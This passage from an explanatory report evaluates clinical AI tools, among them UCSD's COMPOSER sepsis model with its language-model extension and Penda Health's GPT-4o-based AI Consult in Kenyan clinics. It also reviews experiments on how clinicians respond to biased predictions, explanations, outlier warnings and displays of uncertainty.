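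Other developers send uncertain cases to a clinician. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* describes a model that predicts whether a patient with sepsis will survive. If the model cannot rule out either outcome, it flags the patient for a clinician to review. The work this creates for clinicians depends on how often a model runs, and COMPOSER makes 24 predictions a day for each patient.

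Hospital managers can use indeterminate results even if nurses never see them. Shashikumar and colleagues propose tracking the rate of these results each week or month and reviewing the model if the rate changes. At UCSD, staff also monitored the typical values of each input and checked sensitivity and PPV every two weeks.

### Sending uncertain scores to a language model

In 2025 the UCSD team described a version that handles a different kind of uncertainty. COMPOSER-LLM still refuses unfamiliar data, but it also uses a language model when the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a range in which many alerts are false. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, explain the steps:

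1. The software searches the patient's notes for passages relevant to a particular sign, such as low blood pressure or a cough.
2. The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, answers whether the sign is present. It does this three times, and the software takes the majority answer.
3. A formula combines the signs to rank 19 conditions by likelihood. They include severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
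4. The software raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has also found a suspected bacterial infection.

A score above 0.75 triggers an alert regardless of what the notes contain. The team ran the system in UCSD's emergency departments for six weeks in 2024 without showing the alerts to staff. The table compares this system with the original on the same 754 visits.

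| | COMPOSER | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| PPV | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 3.4 | 0.86 |

In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from about one every 90 minutes to one every six hours. However, the article's counting rules favour the new version. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. If severe sepsis ranked third for someone with pancreatitis, the system could therefore raise an alert in real use that the study would not have counted as false. The PPV in practice could be well below 58%.

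The test also included only patients whose score exceeded 0.5 at least once. Its sensitivity therefore excludes septic patients whose scores stayed low and those for whom COMPOSER withheld every prediction. Reading the notes might help with some of these patients, particularly when laboratory results are missing, but the study did not test this.

Two doctors from the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. *COMPOSER-LLM*, a blog post about the work, argues that counting these alerts as correct raises the "effective" PPV above 80%. An alert for an infection can be useful even if the patient never develops sepsis, but a doctor who already suspects the infection may learn nothing from it. The higher figure also changes the alert's target from sepsis to suspected bacterial infection.

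### Results from other hospitals

Boussina and colleagues called for randomised trials at several centres. In a later multicentre study, *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025), Gross, Donahue and colleagues instead used COMPOSER's scores to sort 34,087 emergency patients with signs of possible sepsis at UCSD and the University of California, Irvine. They wanted to know which patients need antibiotics most urgently, so they did not test the alert or COMPOSER's ability to withhold a prediction.

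The reported figures suggest that the score separates patients about equally well at Irvine and UCSD. Among patients the score classed as probably septic, 46% had sepsis at Irvine and 43% at UCSD. Among those it classed as possibly septic, 14% had sepsis at Irvine and 15% at UCSD. The Irvine result is more informative because the UCSD records began in 2016 and so overlap with the period that supplied COMPOSER's training data.

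Members of the team that built COMPOSER took part in all of these studies. *Study: Leveraging AI to Enhance How Physicians Approach Sepsis Care* (2026), a UC San Diego Health announcement about a different sepsis tool, discloses that three of them cofounded and own shares in Clairyon, a digital health company. An independent trial would therefore carry more weight. It would also need to report the indeterminate rate at each hospital, because the stored examples came from UCSD, and COMPOSER could withhold many more predictions at a hospital that orders fewer blood tests.

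## AI Consult: a language model that reviews visits in Kenyan clinics

COMPOSER can compare a new patient with stored examples because it describes every patient with the same 40 numbers. A large language model accepts any text a clinician types, so its developers have no fixed list of inputs to check and no list of the diseases it covers. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses such a model in a tool called AI Consult, which checks clinicians' work during ordinary visits.

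Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and treats people of all ages for almost anything. Penda had already tried reminders based on decision trees. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year of the introduction of these reminders and other work to improve quality, but the reminders covered only some common conditions. Most of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, which paid for the study and makes the language model.

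### When the model reads the record

In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. The second version, from January 2025, runs by itself. When a clinician finishes typing in a key field (the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

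- Green appears as a tick and means the model has no concerns.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up about a serious safety problem. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. At first it called the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early testers saw nothing when the model had no concerns, so they waited in case a warning was coming. Penda added the green tick to show them that none was. Replies then slowed as many clinicians began using the tool, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

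### How Penda built in local guidelines

Penda wrote prompts for GPT-4o, which are instructions that the software sends with each record, and did not retrain the model. The prompts describe the clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines, define the three colours and give sample cases. One instruction is to expect an arm measurement, used to detect malnutrition, only for children between six months and five years old. Another is not to mark clinicians down for omitting tests that only a larger hospital can do.

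Instructions in ordinary language can contradict each other without anyone noticing. Penda's published prompt for vital signs puts a breathing complaint under yellow if no breathing rate or oxygen level was recorded. Further down in the prompt, the same omission "triggers Red", and a sample case of a four-year-old with a cough gets red. Two similar children could therefore get different colours, so that one visit produces a bell and the other a pop-up. A developer who ran a single test case might miss this, because the model could happen to return the intended colour.

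### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software recorded the model's responses but hid them. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They used five-point scales, on which a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

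| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, but about half of the treatment plans still contained one. These rates are uncertain because two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than they would have by chance. The doctors also saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in history-taking may reflect better recording.

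Korom and colleagues also had two newer OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% based on GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% based on o3's, compared with 12.7% based on the doctors' ratings. One possible reason for the difference is that clinicians had learned to write notes that language models rate more highly.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the group without it were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than four in ten patients answered. Patients' behaviour is also a poor guide to the quality of their treatment, since those given unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only suitable ones (12.3%).

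### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

At first the alerts had little effect. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the model's last response on at least one part of the visit was still red. Early in the rollout this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, though only one group could see the alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, judged most of them good, and concluded that they had to persuade clinicians to use them.

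In March, respected colleagues at each clinic began coaching the others, and managers showed clinicians how their rate compared with their peers'. Penda also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because a warning about a drug comes too late if the patient has already collected it. The share left in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% after that.

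Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response to at least one part of the visit was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but did not fall in the other group. The extra checking made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

Rewarding clinicians for lowering the share left in red is risky, because they can lower it by following bad advice as well as good. Penda therefore also needs to know how often the advice is wrong.

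### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a larger test of patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool.

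The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

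WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but omits that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjusted and unadjusted results can differ in direction because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and under 9% of the control group's, so a high failure rate there would have made the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison but does not establish a benefit.

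The trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and co-author Bilal Mateen told WEMU that about 139,000 people would be needed to find a meaningful difference. They also did not add incentives to follow the advice, though Penda had done so in March. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout period ended. If clinicians who had learned from the alerts were assigned to the control group, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

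The written records improved again. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. However, there was no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

### How often the advice is harmful

The same doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. The doctors thought the clinician's choice to follow or disregard the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

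A review of red alerts can reveal bad warnings but not missing ones, some of which appear in Penda's safety reports. In one case, the tool failed to object to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and in another it overlooked a positive test for a stomach infection. Both were inherent failures. A third report describes an implementation failure, in which a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died even though the model had produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen. The pop-ups were not reliably visible at that stage of the rollout, so the clinician may never have seen them.

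The most detailed safety figures come from the first version of the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by doctors of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the visits, but in 115 (7.8%) it included something potentially harmful, most often an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of those 115 visits (58%). They made some change in 38% of all visits, so there is no sign that they were warier of the harmful advice. Follow-up found no patient who had been harmed. In 118 visits, the advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes.

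Penda's own staff had earlier rated 99 responses from the first version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by their standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably judged harm by different standards. A developer who reports a harm rate should therefore publish the definition of harm and say who applied it.

### Limiting a general model by task

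The developers of the COPD model in the *SMART* template could name the patients it covers because they trained it to make one prediction from one kind of record. GPT-4o learned from text on a vast range of subjects, so it can write fluent advice about any disease, including those it handles badly. Nobody can tell from its training which diseases those are, but a developer can instead limit the task the model is given.

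Penda did this partly by restricting the questions clinicians could ask. In the first version, they chose from fixed prompts instead of typing their own, according to the study *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. The table shows how the tool limits the task and what each limit does not resolve.

| Limit | How AI Consult applies it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
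| Permitted questions | The model comments only on set parts of the visit | The record may concern any disease |
| Required inputs | The prompt asks for red if all vital signs are missing | The model may overlook the gap |
| Sources | The prompt summarises local guidelines | The model can still draw on its training, and some clinicians found the guidance out of date |
| Cases for referral | The prompt recommends referral for tests the clinic cannot do, and urgent action in suspected emergencies | Nothing stops the model from advising on a case it handles badly |

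The model may not follow its prompt, so ordinary code can enforce some of these limits more reliably. A few lines of software can check whether a pregnant woman's blood pressure is missing and give the same result every time. The model is more useful for judgements that nobody can write as a rule, such as whether a diagnosis fits the notes.

The prompts also require the model to choose exactly one of the three colours, so unlike COMPOSER, it cannot withhold a response. Penda could add a fourth option for cases the model cannot assess, and test whether the model uses it when it should.

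Developers can also state which patients the evidence covers. The trial excluded people who needed immediate emergency treatment, so it cannot show whether the tool's emergency advice works. Only 136 of its 9,347 patients were over 55. The safety review included 14 people aged 60 or over and found no harmful advice for them, but with so few patients the true rate could be as high as 19%.

### Changing one detail at a time

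To find where the advice becomes unreliable, a developer can take records for which doctors have agreed on the right response, change one detail and see whether the advice changes. Here are five tests for an invented four-year-old with a cough and fast breathing:

| Change to the record or prompt | What the advice should do |
|---|---|
| Reword "fair general condition" as "FGC", a local abbreviation | Stay the same |
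| Remove the breathing rate | Ask for it |
| Insert "no fever" beside a temperature of 39 °C | Point out the contradiction |
| List the colours in a different order | Stay the same |
| Send the same record again | Stay the same |

The developer has to run the last test first, because the model's answers vary even when nothing changes. Suppose the colour changes in 12 of 200 records when they are repeated and in 30 of 200 when they are reworded. Rewording then accounts only for the rise from 6% to 15%. The developer should separately count the cases in which the advice should have changed but did not, because a model that always answered yellow would pass every test of staying the same. The direction of a change also matters, since a change from red to green is more dangerous than one from green to yellow.

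*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, reports that researchers in Rwanda tested language models and local clinicians on written cases, scoring 11 aspects of each answer on a five-point scale. The models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the clinicians. When the researchers gave the models the cases in Kinyarwanda, the models' scores fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points but stayed above the clinicians' scores. A small average drop could mean slightly worse answers to every case or very bad answers to a few, so a developer would also need the results for each case.

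The errors in Penda's real records suggest which details to change first. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of the 1,469 responses. In 14 of these, the model misread a drug name or an abbreviation, including "FGC", which it took to mean female genital circumcision. In eight, it contradicted the notes, for example by ruling out dehydration when the clinician had not recorded checking for it. In another eight, it misinterpreted a measurement, for example by flagging an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that can be normal in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level. The reviewers did not vary these details systematically, so the counts don't measure how often each one causes an error.

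All the results for AI Consult come from GPT-4o. Penda designed the tool so that the model can be replaced. A model from 2026 may well make fewer of these mistakes, but it may also make new ones, so Penda would have to rerun the whole set of altered cases before switching.

### Whether the model's own signals predict errors

A developer can ask a language model how confident it is, but the model generates that figure as it does any other text, so the figure may not match the error rate. AI Consult gives a similar signal as a colour instead of a percentage, and Korom and colleagues compared these colours with the doctors' ratings. The table shows how often the doctors found an error, by the colour of the model's last response.

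| Last colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about the history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about the choice of tests. Even for treatment, a third of the visits with a green tick contained an error. Automation bias encourages clinicians to take the tick as an all-clear, which will often be wrong. The colours also describe the clinician's work, not the model's confidence in its own advice, so they cannot show when a suggestion is harmful.

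Developers can instead ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. COMPOSER's language-model version already runs each question three times and takes the majority answer. Suppose a developer wants to compare agreement with stated confidence for a model that answers 75 of 100 clinical questions correctly. The developer records the model's stated confidence, then asks it each question five times.

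| Signal | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 95% confidence | 60 | 47 | 78% |
| States 80% confidence | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| All five answers agree | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Answers differ | 40 | 21 | 53% |

The stated confidence is badly calibrated. Weighting each gap by its share of the questions gives an average overstatement of 14 percentage points:

0.6 × (95 − 78.3) + 0.4 × (80 − 70) = 14

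Confidence is also a weak guide to which answers are wrong. If a doctor reviewed the 40 questions with lower confidence, she would find 12 of the 25 errors, compared with about ten in 40 questions chosen at random. The 40 questions with differing answers contain 19 errors. The other six wrong answers were the same all five times, so repeating the questions cannot expose them. Real models may do better or worse on either signal, so a developer has to run this comparison on clinical cases before showing either signal to clinicians.

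Agreement also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature before softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose "red" scores 0.3 higher than "yellow" and no other word is plausible. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses red 57% of the time, and three answers all agree 27% of the time. AI Consult ran at 0.1 in the trial. With the same scores, it would choose red 95% of the time at that setting, and three answers would agree 86% of the time. Penda would have to repeat the question at a higher temperature for disagreement to show much of the model's uncertainty.

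### Whether fewer errors on average is enough

Supporters argue that clinics should judge the tool against the care patients get without it. In the safety review, doctors had a safety concern about 37% of the clinicians' original notes, while 7.8% of the tool's responses contained harmful advice. The rollout reduced all four kinds of error, and the language model costs about four cents per patient. WEMU describes a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose whose clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Robert Korom told TIME that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." OpenAI says the main obstacle is the gap between what models can do and how people use them in practice.

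That last claim is only partly right. Coaching at Penda clearly made the tool more effective, but it would not have corrected the advice that missed a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. Coaching can also lead clinicians to trust the tool more and so follow more of its bad suggestions.

A tool can also lower the average error rate while making care worse for one group of patients. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 100 of them pregnant, and clinicians make errors with 35% of both groups. With the tool, errors fall from 315 to 252 among the other patients but rise from 35 to 45 among the pregnant women. The overall rate still drops from 35% to about 30%, close to the improvement in diagnosis that Penda measured. No evidence shows that this has happened at Penda, but pregnancy is a sensible place to look, because of the safety report and because one clinician asked for updated guidelines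 for pregnant women.

The evidence supports using the tool as a second check in clinics like Penda's, with clinicians still making the decisions, but not relying on a green tick or assuming that the benefit extends to groups who were rare in the studies. Penda could test the tool in those groups because it already logs more than 8,000 responses a day along with the final records. Doctors could rate a sample of responses for pregnant or older patients instead of waiting for enough of these patients to appear in a random sample.

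## Experiments on how clinicians respond to warnings about an algorithm

Clinicians at Penda often followed AI Consult's harmful advice, and nothing on the screen marked it as worse than the rest. A developer who knows where a system tends to fail can warn clinicians in several ways, but a warning helps patients only if clinicians notice it and change what they do.

### Five ways to communicate a limit

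| Method | Example | What the clinician must notice | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before use | A course explains that an X-ray classifier may detect chest drains instead of collapsed lungs | That this patient is the kind of case the course described | Remember the lesson and check the X-ray without relying on the output |
| Standing label | A notice says that a kidney score is for adults only | That the label exists and the patient falls outside it | Disregard the score |
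| Warning on one case | A message beside a dose says that the patient's weight is above the model's limit | The message, before prescribing | Decide whether the problem matters for this patient |
| Displayed uncertainty | A screen shows a risk of 12%, with a range of 4% to 30% | How wide the range is, and whether it crosses a treatment threshold | Get more information, or rely more on other evidence |
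| Withheld output | "No prediction" appears where the score would be | That the patient has no result, which is different from a low risk | Assess the patient without the software |

Training and labels don't interrupt anyone, but they depend on clinicians' memory. A nurse may learn in January to ignore sepsis scores from the first hour without a blood count, and not need that rule until June. The other three methods show clinicians the information alongside the patient's data, but the software has to detect the problem itself, which is easy for a weight above a set limit and much harder for an unfamiliar disease.

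Withholding the output is the only method that keeps clinicians from seeing a wrong answer, but they also lose any correct answers that the software withholds.

Developers often add an explanation to an algorithm's output, such as a saliency map that highlights the parts of an X-ray that influenced the result. An explanation does not describe the algorithm's limits, so clinicians have to work out for themselves that something is wrong. Regulatory guidance has nevertheless suggested that explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

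### Diagnosing patients with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested that suggestion in a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician worked through up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each case, the clinician judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD each were to be the cause.

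The first two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians (226) also saw an image explanation with each prediction. The ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed with each model, with 95% confidence intervals.

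| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased model, three per patient, so a loss of 11.3 points means about one more wrong judgement in nine. The loss was mainly in specificity, meaning clinicians more often accepted a diagnosis the patient did not have, which could lead to unnecessary treatment.

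Clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate with the biased model than clinicians who saw none. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment doesn't prove that explanations are useless. Researchers would need roughly 4,000 clinicians to reliably detect a true benefit of 2.3 points. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would leave clinicians using the biased model about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

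Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than good predictions raised it. If clinicians responded as they did in the experiment when predictions came without explanations, AI would lower their overall accuracy once more than about 20% of cases had biased predictions. In practice the threshold could be lower, because clinicians who rarely see an error may trust the model more than those in the experiment, where half of the AI predictions were biased.

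The experiment was online and used written cases, not real patients. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34. More experienced clinicians might resist bad predictions better, but there is little evidence on whether they do. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* compared radiographers with students. The radiographers were more accurate whether the AI's feedback was right or wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant, and some of the radiographers may have qualified only recently.

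### Why the explanations did not protect clinicians

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the explanations for the biased model to be obvious. The pictures highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the patient's condition, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

To benefit from the picture, a clinician had to look at it, see that the highlighted area was irrelevant, conclude that the model was unreliable for this patient and disregard its prediction. The accuracy figures don't show which of these steps failed. The participants were clinicians who make treatment decisions, and other people may understand such pictures better. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that developers need better tools to explain a model's decisions to clinicians in a way they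 can understand.

A plain message, such as "this prediction relies on an area outside the lungs", would let the clinician skip the first two steps. But the software would have to detect the problem reliably, and if it could, the developer might do better to withhold the prediction.

Explanations also seem to add little when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with the predictions and a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

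Some experiments cannot test whether explanations protect against errors in an algorithm's advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, a limitation its researchers acknowledge. When the advice is always right, any display that makes clinicians agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if the same display would also make them follow bad advice.

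Training might help clinicians interpret explanations. Coaching at Penda changed how clinicians responded to alerts, but it taught them to act on the tool's advice. To guard against automation bias, clinicians need to know when to doubt that advice. Suman Pal, a hospital doctor at the University of New Mexico who was not involved in Jabbour's experiment, told The Hospitalist that more research is needed on how to teach clinicians about AI's limits.

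### Intensive-care doctors who received unsafe doses

Written cases leave out the patient, the monitor and the nurse waiting for a decision. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) included all three in a simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Their paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, describes how 19 intensive-care doctors took part wearing eye-tracking glasses. The doctors were 33 years old on average and had between two months and 14 years of intensive-care experience.

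In each scenario, the doctor assessed a patient and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed a safe or unsafe recommendation, and the doctor could keep or change the doses. The researchers made up the recommendations instead of taking them from the AI Clinician. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation used in real systems of this type, which covered similar patients in the training data, predicted mortality, the most influential measurements and the difference in estimated value between treatments.

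Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. The doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the dose, but there is no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what.

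The researchers also recorded how far the doctors' final doses were from the recommended ones. The table compares these distances with how much the doctors disagreed before seeing any advice, measured as the average distance between a doctor's dose and the group's average dose.

| | Disagreement before advice | Distance from safe advice | Distance from unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid (mL an hour) | 217 | 171 | 155 |
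| Vasopressor (micrograms per kg a minute) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The doctors' final vasopressor doses were more than seven times as far from the unsafe advice as they typically were from each other. Their final fluid doses were about as close to the unsafe advice as to the safe advice. Doctors differ so much about fluid that an unsafe amount may look like an ordinary difference of opinion. A warning would probably be more useful for fluid than for a vasopressor dose that already looks wrong.

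These distances do not give the share of doctors who rejected the unsafe advice. Nagendran and colleagues also calculated how much the advice influenced each doctor:

Influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

An influence score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. Suppose the screen recommends an unsafe vasopressor dose of 0.50. One doctor planned 0.20 and keeps that dose. Another planned 0.10 and moves up to 0.20. Both end 0.30 below the recommendation, but the first doctor's score is 0 and the second's is 0.25. The second doctor doubled the dose because of the bad advice, although both doctors seem to have rejected it if only their final doses are compared. Researchers therefore need each doctor's first dose and a definition of rejection before they can report how often doctors rejected unsafe advice. The time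 a doctor spent looking at the screen did not clearly predict the influence score.

The doctors rated explanations 3.2 out of 4 on average, but gave the display of similar past patients only 1.4. Their ratings did not match how much they looked at each explanation. Developers who rely on questionnaires to choose a display could therefore pick one that doctors like but rarely use.

Nagendran and colleagues showed all four explanations at once, so they could not tell whether any one would have worked better alone. Another experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, separated some of these effects by giving each doctor 16 written cases. In some cases, doctors saw only the patient's data. In others, they also saw information from other doctors, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation. The comparison with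 information from other doctors matters because doctors may change a dose after any second opinion, whether it comes from a person or from software.

### The experiment that COMPOSER's developers cite

An explicit warning requires less interpretation than an explanation. Shashikumar and colleagues argue that simply flagging unusual cases is likely to help users detect and correct a model's mistakes. They cite *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Members of the public on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

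The fourth experiment tested warnings on 800 people. Each saw eight apartments, including two very unusual ones. Both had three bathrooms and only one bedroom, one in 726 square feet and the other in 350. Half of the participants saw a message that these two apartments might be outliers. Separately, half could see how the model calculated its price. The table gives the average estimates, and lower ones are better because the model overpriced both apartments.

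| Apartment | Calculation visible, no message | Calculation hidden, no message | Calculation visible, message | Calculation hidden, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who could see the calculation corrected the model less than those who could not, probably because the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout. The message lowered their estimates by 11% for the larger apartment and 14% for the smaller one. With the message, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

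Another possible remedy is for clinicians to make their own judgment before they see the algorithm's advice. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its calculation then corrected its mistakes about as well as those who could not. The doctors in the simulation suite also chose their doses before seeing any advice, which may have helped them resist the unsafe vasopressor doses. A doctor who sees a recommendation on first opening a patient's record would not have this protection.

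### Whether the apartment result applies to clinicians

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for experts or for tasks such as medical diagnosis. Clinicians know far more about patients than most people know about New York property, so they might make better use of a warning. But there are several reasons to expect a smaller effect in a hospital.

Anyone can see that three bathrooms are too many for a tiny apartment once a message draws attention to them. But COMPOSER's test doesn't identify what is unusual about a patient, so a nurse who is told only that the case is unusual may have nothing to check.

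The apartment messages were also always correct, since they marked only apartments that the model had overpriced, while COMPOSER probably withholds many predictions for patients who are not unusual. The participants saw two messages in one sitting and had no other work to do, while a nurse might see dozens in a shift. The experiment shows that an accurate, specific message can help people correct a model, but it doesn't estimate the effect of frequent, often mistaken messages on a ward.

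### How existing systems show uncertainty

A system can show uncertainty with every output instead of choosing which cases need a warning. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2024), Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 systems. Ninety expressed some uncertainty, but 68 of those gave only a probability, such as a 70% risk. A few gave a range around the probability or used natural frequencies, such as "10 out of 100 people like you". The review counted any tool that its developers had made public, so these figures don't show what most clinicians see at work.

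A single percentage can mean several things. The review gives the example of BASH-GN, a tool that estimates the risk of sleep apnoea, a condition in which a person repeatedly stops breathing during sleep. For one set of inputs, it returned a risk of 30.9% and the words "low risk". A reader could take this to mean that 31% of similar patients have sleep apnoea, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep. A natural frequency, such as "31 out of 100 similar patients have sleep apnoea", would make the meaning clear.

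A risk estimate of 31% would not, on its own, show a clinician how much to trust it. The estimate is fairly reliable if the model's data support any risk from 29% to 33%, but almost worthless if they support anything from 5% to 95%. Few of the 130 systems showed this difference.

The range around a risk estimate matters most when it crosses a treatment threshold, such as the 10% risk at which GPs in England consider statins. If a patient's estimated risk is 12% with a range of 11% to 13%, the whole range is above the threshold. If the range is 4% to 30%, the GP may want to repeat a blood pressure reading or ask more about family history before deciding. A clinician who can't get more information still has to choose, and the wide range may only make the choice more uncomfortable.

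Risk categories can also hide uncertainty. Only 35 of the reviewed papers explained how their system sorted patients into categories such as low and high risk, and 17 of these used arbitrary cut-offs. A doctor may read "high risk" as an instruction to treat, although the developer never compared the benefits and harms of treatment at that cut-off.

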